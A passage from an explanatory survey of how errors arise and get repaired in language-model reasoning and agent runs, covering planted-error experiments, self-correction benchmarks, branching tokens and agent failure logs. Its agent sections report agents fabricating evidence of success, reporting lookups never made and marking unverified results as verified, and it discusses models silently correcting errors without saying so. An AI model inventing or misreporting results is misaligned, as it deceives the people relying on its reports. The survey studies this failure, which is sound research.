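Eight open models tried the problems with and without these first steps. Seven did worse with them, typically by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, and Qwen3-235B-A22B did equally well either way. Those drops amount to only about two to six of the 53 problems. They are also far smaller than the differences in the altered-summary experiment, even though the researchers kept only first steps from which two models had failed to recover. People identified the actual errors in just two of the 53 steps, so some of the others may be unhelpful rather than wrong.

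Liao and colleagues also used the correlation to save computation by discarding weak first steps (covered in a later section). This can work even if weak first steps don't cause the failures, as long as they predict them.

### Evidence that the last step matters most

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, reach the opposite conclusion, which they call late-stage fragility. They took correct solutions to GSM8K problems and altered one step, either by slightly changing a number or by reversing an operator, such as replacing plus with minus. Qwen2.5-7B then continued from the altered step. Their method for checking late steps more closely, ASCoT, is based on the results:

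| Alteration | Altered step | Steps left | Accuracy afterwards (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 of 4 | 2 | 81.11 | 14.64 |
| Number | 3 of 4 | 1 | 66.19 | 29.56 |
| Number | 4 of 4 | 0 | 44.06 | 51.69 |
| Operator | 2 of 3 | 1 | 78.28 | 17.91 |
| Operator | 3 of 3 | 0 | 39.41 | 56.78 |
| Operator | 2 of 2 | 0 | 54.88 | 43.97 |

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by "semantic commitment", the idea that as a solution proceeds, the model becomes tied to what it has written and less able to reconsider it. But the experiment does not measure commitment, and a simpler explanation is that a later error leaves the model fewer steps in which to correct it. In one of their examples, a baker makes 120 cookies, sells a quarter of them and bakes 30 more. If the model writes 120 / 4 = 25 in its first step, it can still correct the number in later steps, but if it writes 90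 + 30 = 115 in the last step, it has already produced its answer.

The operator errors support the simpler explanation. An error in step 2 lowered accuracy by 17.91 points when one step followed and by 43.97 when none did. Greater difficulty cannot explain the larger drop, because the solutions with no further step came from easier problems, which the model normally solved 98.85 percent of the time, compared with 96.19 percent for the others. For number errors, each additional remaining step roughly halved the drop, from 51.69 to 29.56 and then to 14.64 points. In the recovery models from the first section, this would correspond to about a 50 percent chance of recovery at each step.

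A fairer comparison would give the model the same number of steps after every error, for instance by having it write two lines of checking after an altered last step. If late errors still did more harm, commitment would be a better explanation.

The evidence for the pattern is also limited. The table has no alterations in step 1, so we can't tell from it whether the first step matters most. An appendix to the same paper reports drops of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points for number errors at steps 2, 3 and 4. These drops barely differ by position, and they are hard to reconcile with the figures in the table.

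Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) added wrong steps before or after a correct chain of clinical reasoning in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, and had Qwen3-8B rate the result. The average quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.540 with the wrong steps at the start and 0.477 with them at the end. No model continued the reasoning from the wrong steps or had a chance to correct them, so the difference reflects how a judge rates a finished text rather than how errors spread. Zhu and colleagues suggest that evaluators may give more weight to what they read last.

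### Frequency, harm and room for repair

The position where errors do most harm when they occur need not be the position that causes most failures. If fₖ is the share of runs whose first error falls at step k, and hₖ is the loss of accuracy from an error there, then step k accounts for a loss of about fₖ × hₖ. The number errors in four-step solutions give values for hₖ. For fₖ, suppose that 10 percent of runs have their first error in one of steps 2 to 4:

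| Step | Loss per error (points) | Share of runs if errors are evenly spread (%) | Resulting loss (points) | Share of runs if early errors are more common (%) | Resulting loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.64 | 3.33 | 0.49 | 7 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 29.56 | 3.33 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 51.69 | 3.33 | 1.72 | 1 | 0.52 |

If errors are spread evenly across the steps, the last step causes the most failures. If early errors are much more common, step 2 causes the most, even though each error there is less harmful. To apply this to real solutions, researchers would need to know how common and how harmful errors are at each step for the same model and problems. The studies above measure the two on different models and problems.

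An inserted error may also be easier to repair than a natural one. When an experimenter changes 30 to 25, the calculation beside it still shows that the number is wrong, and the model would probably have got it right on its own. A model that misreads the question in its first step may produce a consistent solution to the wrong problem, so nothing in the later steps reveals the mistake. It may also misread the question again when it checks its work. A natural error at step 2 could therefore cause a much larger drop than the 14.64 points measured for an inserted one.

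Room for repair does not explain everything either. In the altered-summary experiment, both models could write as much as they liked after the error. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 more tokens on average and still gave the right answer only 37 percent of the time. The altered text resembles the wrong attempts that Cheng and colleagues put in models' prompts. Those attempts also lowered accuracy, although the models had room to think. A model may be less likely to start again after a complete and plausible solution than after an unfinished first approach.

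So the two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. Flawed first steps from real runs lowered scores by up to about 11 points, and errors in numbers with two steps left lowered them by about 15. The large drops, from 34 to 66 points, came from errors in a final step or in a text that already looked like a finished solution.

### Branching tokens

Within a step, only some tokens may affect the final answer. At a branching token, or forking token, a different choice would substantially change how likely each outcome is. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched for such tokens in text from GPT-3.5. At each position, they substituted other tokens that were likely under the model, had it complete the text many times, and recorded the final answers. They then used a statistical model to find positions where the mix of answers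 changed abruptly. Some of these positions were at unremarkable tokens such as punctuation marks.

This is similar to Monte Carlo labelling, but for tokens instead of steps. If 70 of 100 continuations starting just before a token reach the right answer, and only 20 of 100 starting just after it do, choosing that token lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points. The method takes a lot of compute. A text of 300 tokens, with two options at each position and 30 completions of each, requires 18,000 completions.

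Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, used a cheaper measure, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning on AIME problems, more than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20 percent were above 0.67. The high-entropy tokens included many words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "suppose" and "however". When the researchers restricted reinforcement learning to this top 20 percent, the models did as well as or better than with training on all tokens.

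However, the 20 percent is a cutoff and doesn't measure how many positions affect the outcome. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which may have nothing to do with the answer. A model may give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities when either would lead to the same answer, or write a wrong digit with near certainty. Resampling measures the effect on the outcome directly, but takes much more compute.

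A branching token is also not necessarily an error. Suppose a model can solve a problem by algebra or by listing cases, and makes far more mistakes with long lists. If it starts listing cases, its chance of getting the right answer falls at once, even though the method is mathematically valid. A human labeller would mark the first error later, at the first wrong case.

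## Can models notice and repair their own mistakes?

A model that has the chance to repair a mistake must still notice that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and replace it with a correct one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures these three abilities separately because a model can have one without the others. In the invoice example from the first section, the model noticed a difference of ten but looked for the cause in the wrong lines, so it did not fix the error.

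Checking also has a cost, since a model that reviews its work may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is then

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

The review helps only if it fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. This means (1 − a) × f must be larger than a × s, where a is the share of answers that were right before the review, f is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and s is the share of right answers it spoils. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so it must fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

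### Early tests

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again in light of the review. The models got no hint about whether the first answer was right. The percentages of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA) were:

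| Model | Test | First answer | After two reviews | With reviews that stop at a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

For the last column, the software compared each answer with the official one and ended the reviews as soon as they matched. Some earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction had used this procedure. Stopping at a match makes s zero, and a model can improve its score on multiple-choice questions just by switching to another option whenever the reviews continue. Without the comparison, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that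 the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and fixing them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. On four of the tasks, people without special training marked the first mistake and agreed with one another almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9 percent of the time.

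To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake once it was located, the researchers cut the chain just before the first mistake and had the model rewrite that step, with up to eight tries to produce a different step. The model then continued from the new step. For comparison, they did the same at a random location.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location (%) | Wrong answers fixed, random location (%) | Right answers spoiled, true location (%) |
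|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck and that models can correct them once told where they are. The second claim is somewhat overstated, since most wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. The method also deletes the mistake, so the model never has to repair a text that still contains it. Using random locations instead produced 29 to 59 percent of the gain, partly because restarting anywhere before the mistake also deletes it.

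Even a perfect locator would not always help. In the object-tracking task, the formula above implies that backtracking does more harm than good once accuracy exceeds 87 percent, though the spoiling rate in that calculation comes from only 45 right answers.

Newer models are much better at locating errors in other models' work. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from the two easier problem sets in *ProcessBench*. It picked the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 correct ones. It had reference solutions to compare them with, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* found that models from 2025 struggled to locate errors even with that help. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that a model may avoid an error when writing its own proof and still miss the same error when checking another.

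### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to fix their mistakes because they can't or because they don't try. He planted the same error in two places. In one version it was in the user's message, for example the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replied. In the other it was in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. He defined the blind spot as

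1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own)/(accuracy when it is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time after a user's error but only 21 percent of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65 percent, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4 percent.

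The two versions differ both in who made the error and in whether the model has to write more. It has to begin a new reply after the user's message, but it can stop after its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effects of these two differences. Adding "Wait" after the error keeps the reply going, and this reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. With thinking turned off, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 4.5 to 79.3 percent, compared with 89.4 percent with thinking on. The result fits the idea that late errors do more harm because they leave less room for repair.

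However, these errors were planted, and many were ones the models would rarely have made themselves. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports more optimistic results. Open models, including some with no special training in long reasoning, often corrected errors planted in their reasoning without being prompted. Some corrections were explicit, while others were made without comment.

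Theron tested whether models notice natural errors as they make them. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated after every step how confident they were that everything so far was correct. At the first error, their average stated confidence was still between 95.1 and 99.9 percent. Theron used AUROC to measure how well stated confidence separated sound steps from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random faulty case as riskier than a random sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Comparing steps at the same position, Theron found AUROCs between 0.500 and 0.561.

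He then edited the confidence figures. Setting the figure at a wrong step to 10 percent rather than 95 percent raised the success rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, but the same change at a correct step lowered it by up to 22.8 points. These models reacted to doubt whether or not it was justified. If doubt raises the success rate by 20 points at a wrong step and lowers it by 20 at a correct one, it helps overall only when more than half of the doubted steps are wrong. All the answers in Tsui's test were wrong, so the benefit he measured from "Wait" does not account for the harm of doubting correct work.

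### Why fine-tuning on corrections is not enough

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. He counted words such as "wait" and "however" in collections used to fine-tune ordinary chat models, and the typical example contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. After he fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent.

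In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) set a harder task, in which a model had to improve its first attempt at a problem without being told whether it was right. Before it was trained to self-correct, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of competition problems at the first attempt and 41.4 percent at the second.

After fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right solutions, the model's second attempt was only 1.8 points better than its first, for two reasons. First, the model got better at correcting the old attempts in its training data but worse at correcting new ones it wrote itself, a mismatch much like exposure bias. Second, it learned to change very little, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch but not the collapse, because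 on the training problems the model can get just as much reward by getting the first attempt right and repeating it as by learning to correct mistakes.

Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages:

1. Reward only the second attempt, and penalise the model for changing how it writes the first. The first attempts keep their flaws, so the model has something to correct.
2. Reward both attempts, and add a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus rewards a correction and punishes a spoiled answer.

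Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. A wrong attempt followed by a right one then gets a higher total reward (1 + α) than two right attempts (2), so the model could in theory increase its reward by making poor first attempts. In practice, first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0 percent and second-attempt accuracy to 64.4 percent.

The change between attempts thus went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Nearly all of this 15.6-point improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers on the second attempt, which happened on 1.4 percent of problems, down from 15.8. The share of problems where the second attempt fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 percent. On programming problems, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, SCoRe increased that share more, from 7.9 to 15.2 percent.

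### Learning from retractions

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems. The typical error in these problems is to begin computing a quantity before computing the quantities it depends on. From the start of training, the researchers included such errors in some of the solutions, each followed immediately by a marker that retracts it.

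On one of the hardest problem sets, accuracy rose from 78 percent with error-free training text to about 95 percent when each step had a 50 percent chance of an inserted error. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one trained with errors saw fewer problems. The inserted errors did not teach the model to make many mistakes. At an insertion rate of 20 percent, it retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem, because a correct step was still always the more likely continuation.

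Noticing mistakes was much easier to learn than fixing them. Even in a model trained only on error-free text, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes) detected about 60 percent of mistakes immediately. Using the classifier to trigger deleting a faulty step and trying again raised accuracy only from 78 to 80 percent. Fine-tuning the same model on retractions with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, also brought no significant improvement. Full fine-tuning worked, but needed about as much training as training a model from scratch.

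This seems to contradict Tsui, who used LoRA successfully on a few thousand examples, but that fine-tuning may have brought out an ability Llama already had. Llama had already learned from a vast range of text, which presumably included people correcting themselves, while Ye and colleagues' model had never seen a retraction.

A model also has to learn how to continue after retracting a step. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), when the model retracts a step, the software deletes the failed branch and inserts a short note on what went wrong. Training on failures taught the model to retract, but not how to continue from the note, so the researchers added artificial notes to the training data.

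### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which learn largely by reinforcement learning on final results, had a small and sometimes negative blind spot in Tsui's tests. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive correction, which follows a visible contradiction or failed check, from proactive correction, in which a model re-examines an earlier step without any such sign. Proactive correction was largely absent in ordinary models but occurred regularly in reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. It matters most for errors that leave no visible sign, such as a misread question. The paper counted only runs that ended with a right answer, so it does not measure how often re-examining earlier steps turns a correct solution into a wrong one.

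A better model does not necessarily fix a larger share of its own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that two weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggested that stronger models make "deeper" errors. The pattern could also be a selection effect, since a strong model gets the easy problems right on the first try and its remaining errors are mostly on hard ones.

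When 2026 models review their work, they still introduce new errors while correcting others. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulator invalidate a research recommendation, then lets them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15. The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by restoring valid recommendations they had initially rejected. Agents have more trouble correcting their mistakes. In *SecondChance* (2026), nine of twelve models corrected none of their errors without a plan, even when a fix existed.

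### Right answers after wrong reasoning

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model's final answer can be right even when its thinking ends in a wrong result. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution, including an arithmetic error, and made four models continue the thinking from there.

In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening contains the error 3 + 4 = 6, so the model concludes in its thinking that she earns $20. In its final answer, the model adds 3 and 4 correctly and gives the right amount, $18, without mentioning the error.

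On GSM8K, the three DeepSeek-R1 models did this in 55 to 77 percent of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6 percent. On harder problems, the hidden corrections still made up 41 to 58 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected itself openly more often. To investigate the cause, Phan and colleagues varied what surrounded the error. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems with a wrong conclusion in the thinking and a right final answer:

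| Model | Standard | "Wait" added | Thinking ended right after the error | Question removed | Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 3.0 | 80.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| R1-8B | 55.1 | 21.8 | 67.3 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| R1-14B | 77.4 | 31.5 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 30.3 | 80.1 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

The word "Wait" lowers the rate of hidden recovery because the models then fix more of the errors openly. Hidden recovery was also common (49 to 72 percent) on newly written problems, so memorised answers don't explain it.

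Phan and colleagues also reject the idea that the models ignore the faulty thinking and solve the problem again, because hidden recovery continued when they removed the question. But in their example, the thinking repeats all the numbers needed, so the model could still solve the problem again from those. A model that can add 3 and 4 will usually get 7 on a second attempt, whether or not it noticed the incorrect 6. Similarly, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) argues that when models recover with the help of a supplied solution, the recovery alone does not show that they identified the error.

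Hidden recovery almost disappears without planted errors, occurring in at most 1.9 percent of all runs. This is partly because few runs reached a wrong conclusion, but even among those that did, only 0 to 11 percent ended with a right answer. This supports the earlier suspicion that planted errors are easier to repair than natural ones.

### Inside the model

Phan and colleagues then compared the models' activations while the models wrote correct answers after either faulty or correct thinking. A linear classifier distinguished the two cases almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.996). Some of this difference must reflect the faulty text itself, but activations also differed between the runs with faulty thinking that recovered and those that did not.

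The researchers subtracted the average activations of the ordinary runs from those of the recovered runs and called the result a critique vector. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope", "wrongly" and "however". Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy after planted errors from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50 percent. Adding it also helped all four models find errors in other solutions, although Qwen3-4B then rejected slightly more of the correct solutions.

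These experiments show that the vector affects correction, but it may represent a general readiness to object rather than detect a particular error. The vector made little difference on standard tests without planted errors. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it helped two of the four models solve one more problem each, and the other two solved no more than before.

### What the visible text can reveal

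A study that locates errors by reading the text would place the first one in the egg problem at "3 + 4 = 6", even though the answer is right. In ordinary runs, a wrong conclusion in the thinking is still a good sign of a wrong answer, because hidden recovery is so rare. The problem is greater in experiments with planted errors, which can make models seem much better at recovery than they are. A recovery rate from such experiments should be checked against natural errors before it is used in the first section's models of error and repair.

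A visible correction is also unreliable evidence that a model has repaired a mistake. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) altered a step in which Nemotron3-Nano appeared to verify its work, and the model's confidence in its answer changed by less than one part in a billion. In other cases, a model gave a wrong answer without using the results of its own checks. This is why *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a change of strategy as an "Aha!" moment only if it improves performance.

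Resampling, the method used to find branching tokens, can also test whether a correction made a difference. When a model writes "Wait" and then corrects itself, continuations can be sampled from just before "Wait" and from just after the correction. If both sets reach the right answer about equally often, the correction probably made little difference.

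## When do agents make the mistake that decides a run?

Experimenters planted most of the errors discussed in the last section. Agent logs contain errors that agents made on their own, along with the output of every command and search, so a reader can trace a failed run back to the step where it went wrong.

### A timeline of failure

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that work through a command line. The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks such as setting up a shared folder with the right access permissions. A test scores each run only on the state of the computer at the end. Seven models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B) each ran in three scaffolds. After removing incomplete runs, the researchers had 1,794 runs of 89 tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed. Claude Opus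 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people then read the whole run and settled every label. The two agreed closely, though seeing the same draft probably made agreement easier.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error was marked at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first visible sign of the error, in runs that had one, at about step 16.

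The median decisive error came at step 7, somewhat earlier than a constant risk per step would predict. If every run lasted 27 steps and two thirds of the runs failed, as they did here, a constant risk would put the median at around step 10. The opening steps may therefore be riskier than later ones. Differences between tasks could also explain the earlier median, because runs of very hard tasks go wrong early, so the runs still exposed to late errors are mostly on easier tasks.

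Subtracting the medians suggests that an agent typically has five steps to correct a decisive error before lock-in. But the median gap between the two was only one step. Both figures can be right, because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. Five invented runs illustrate this:

| Run | Decisive error (step) | Lock-in (step) | Gap (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
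| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| C | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| D | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| E | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

Three of the five runs lock in immediately or one step later, and these determine the median gap. The long gaps in runs B and C barely affect that median, but they delay lock-in enough to move the median lock-in point to step 12.

In 39 percent of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error. In 44 percent it came at least three steps later, and in about a fifth it came more than ten steps later. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the first visible sign typically appears around ten steps after the decisive error, but this figure is uncertain because they got it by comparing medians.

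One of their examples shows how long an error can stay hidden. GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. In step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into its folder with "cd". The command printed nothing, and the agent took this for success, since "cd" normally prints nothing when it works. But the agent was still in the folder where it had started, because a command of this form stays in the current folder, without an error message, if the search finds no repository.

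In step 6 the agent set up a branch for its work. The annotators marked this step as lock-in because the agent never questioned its location again. Up to step 22 it wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder, and no command failed. In step 23 it tried to add the pages to the repository, and git, the version-control program, returned an error because it found no repository. This was the first sign of the mistake, 21 steps after it occurred and 17 after lock-in. The agent could presumably still have recovered by moving the finished pages to the right folder.

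### Causes of decisive errors

The annotators also assigned a cause to each decisive error. They called an error epistemic if the agent ignored, forgot or misread information that would have let it avoid the error.

| Group | Cause | Share of failed runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | Acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7 |
| | Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9 |
| | Misreading output | 4.4 |
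| | Ignoring contrary evidence | 4.1 |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7 |
| Competence (32.8%) | Lacking knowledge of the field or tool | 24.0 |
| | Failing to carry out a reasonable plan | 8.8 |
| Environment (9.4%) | External obstacle | 8.8 |
| | Other | 0.6 |

In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an unchecked assumption when it had to create the folder /srv/shared. It first tried with "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights, but "sudo" was not installed. It then ran a line that would create the folder without "sudo" and, only if that worked, use "sudo" to add a user group. The error was again that "sudo" was missing, so the first step must have worked and the folder existed. But the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, built a substitute elsewhere, and ended by checking the access rules on the wrong folder.

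The epistemic and competence groups are hard to separate cleanly. Even with the information on the screen, an agent has to know how the command line works to draw the right conclusion from it. Annotators who know the solution may also see what the output implied more easily than the agent did. Still, epistemic errors were the largest group overall, and their share ranged from 44 to 80 percent across the 21 combinations of model and scaffold.

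### Errors in successful runs

A run can succeed even when the agent makes errors. Zhao and colleagues found that agents repaired at least one error in 71 percent of successful runs. These repairs took a median of 5 steps, while failed repair attempts took a median of 12.

Error messages and other signals were about equally common in successful runs (74 percent) and failed ones (72 percent). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92 percent of the successful runs and 37 percent of the failed ones. The researchers conclude that recovery depends less on seeing a signal than on acting on it. The comparison exaggerates the difference, however, because it counts responses throughout a successful run, which has no lock-in, but only those before lock-in in a failed run. In the website example, the error message came at step 23, too late for any response to count.

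*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows individual errors instead of whole runs. It covers 1,259 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, working as agents that operate desktop programs and websites. Two language models proposed labels, and three researchers checked all of them. The agents recovered without help from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52 percent. Recovery took a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, though one recovery took 78 steps.

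Recovering from an error did not guarantee success. Agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent where they recovered from some, and 20.6 percent where they recovered from none. Partial recovery was no better than none, probably because one remaining error is often enough to fail a task. Some errors do no lasting harm even if the agent never repairs them, since agents sometimes succeeded without recovering from any.

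After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type but only 47.5 percent of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But a type of error that an agent has already fixed is likely to be one of the easier types, so the difference could arise without any learning.

### After lock-in

Few of the failed terminal runs stopped soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted them by what the agent mainly did in the steps that remained:

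| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs (%) | Share of all steps after lock-in (%) | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops or admits failure | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24 | 39 | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15 | 29 | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28 | 15 | 9 |
| Claims success with invented evidence | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem used the most steps. They detected that something was wrong and made individually plausible repairs, but they had misidentified the cause. The model in the invoice example had the same difficulty.

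Agents invented evidence of success in 26 percent of failed runs, including runs in which this was not the main behaviour. In 84 percent of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median starting point was the lock-in step itself. The researchers infer that fabrication is a response to failure and not its cause. The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an agent that invents a result usually stops trying to get a real one. Annotators looking for the last point at which recovery seemed possible may therefore place lock-in at the fabrication.

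### How a false belief spreads

Wang and colleagues, whose study appears in the first section, traced failures in systems where several agents work together. Most of the 95 failed runs they studied come from two systems. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles for each question.

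The error that led to failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through a run. Many runs were short, and in a nine-step run this would be the second step. The failing output came a median of 67% of the run's length after the error. As the first section described, these errors often come before the step human annotators mark as decisive.

An agent usually wrote a false belief into a plan or a list of facts it kept for the task. It then sent the belief to another agent, which assumed it was true and used it in a search or a tool call. The median run had five recorded links between the original error and the failure.

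About a quarter of the original errors were fabrications, such as an agent reporting a lookup it never made. In some, an agent gave a tool a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" instead of a real file path, and the tool reported success. Another 42 percent were wrong decisions that agents made despite having adequate information. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or different task at the start, so the team never saw the real question.

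In 72 percent of the failed runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. For example, an agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", and then reported the gyms as verified.

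Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that the agents were stuck in a loop and made a new plan. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

Claude, an AI model, did all of this annotation, and Wang and colleagues don't report how closely human annotators would agree with it. The sample also contains no successful runs, where agents may leave just as much contrary evidence unused, for instance when an unreliable web page contradicts a correct answer. The 88 percent figure therefore doesn't establish that using the evidence would usually have prevented the failure.

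### Early and late errors in research tasks

Agents that search the web to answer difficult questions also tend to adopt a false belief early. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds. They divided each run into spans, or stretches of work towards one local goal, such as checking a source. Language models proposed which spans contained errors, and human experts made the final decision.

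One question described a snooker match through a list of clues and asked for the total number of points. In its first span, the agent settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking all the clues. One clue was about the year the losing player turned professional. The agent looked up Zhao Xintong, found 2016, and counted the clue as satisfied, although Zhao had won that match. In later searches, it tried to confirm the referee for the same match instead of looking for another match, and it never found the correct answer.

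In failed runs, the first error most often came near the start or the end. The early cluster fits cases like the snooker question. The late cluster probably occurs because agents make their riskiest moves near the end. Errors appeared in 60.5 percent of spans where the agent chose between candidates and 51.8 percent of spans where it wrote its final answer, but in only 2.9 percent of spans spent searching.

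These rates overstate how often an agent makes a new mistake at the end, because the annotators also marked a span as an error if it relied on or repeated an earlier mistake. For example, a final answer based on the wrong snooker match counts as another error. First errors can't rely on or repeat earlier ones, and they still cluster late.

The annotators counted only mistakes that the agent left uncorrected. They found at least one in 36.9 percent of successful runs and 97.3 percent of failed ones. In some of the successful runs, the agent reached the right answer through claims that its evidence did not support.

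### One mistake or gradual drift?

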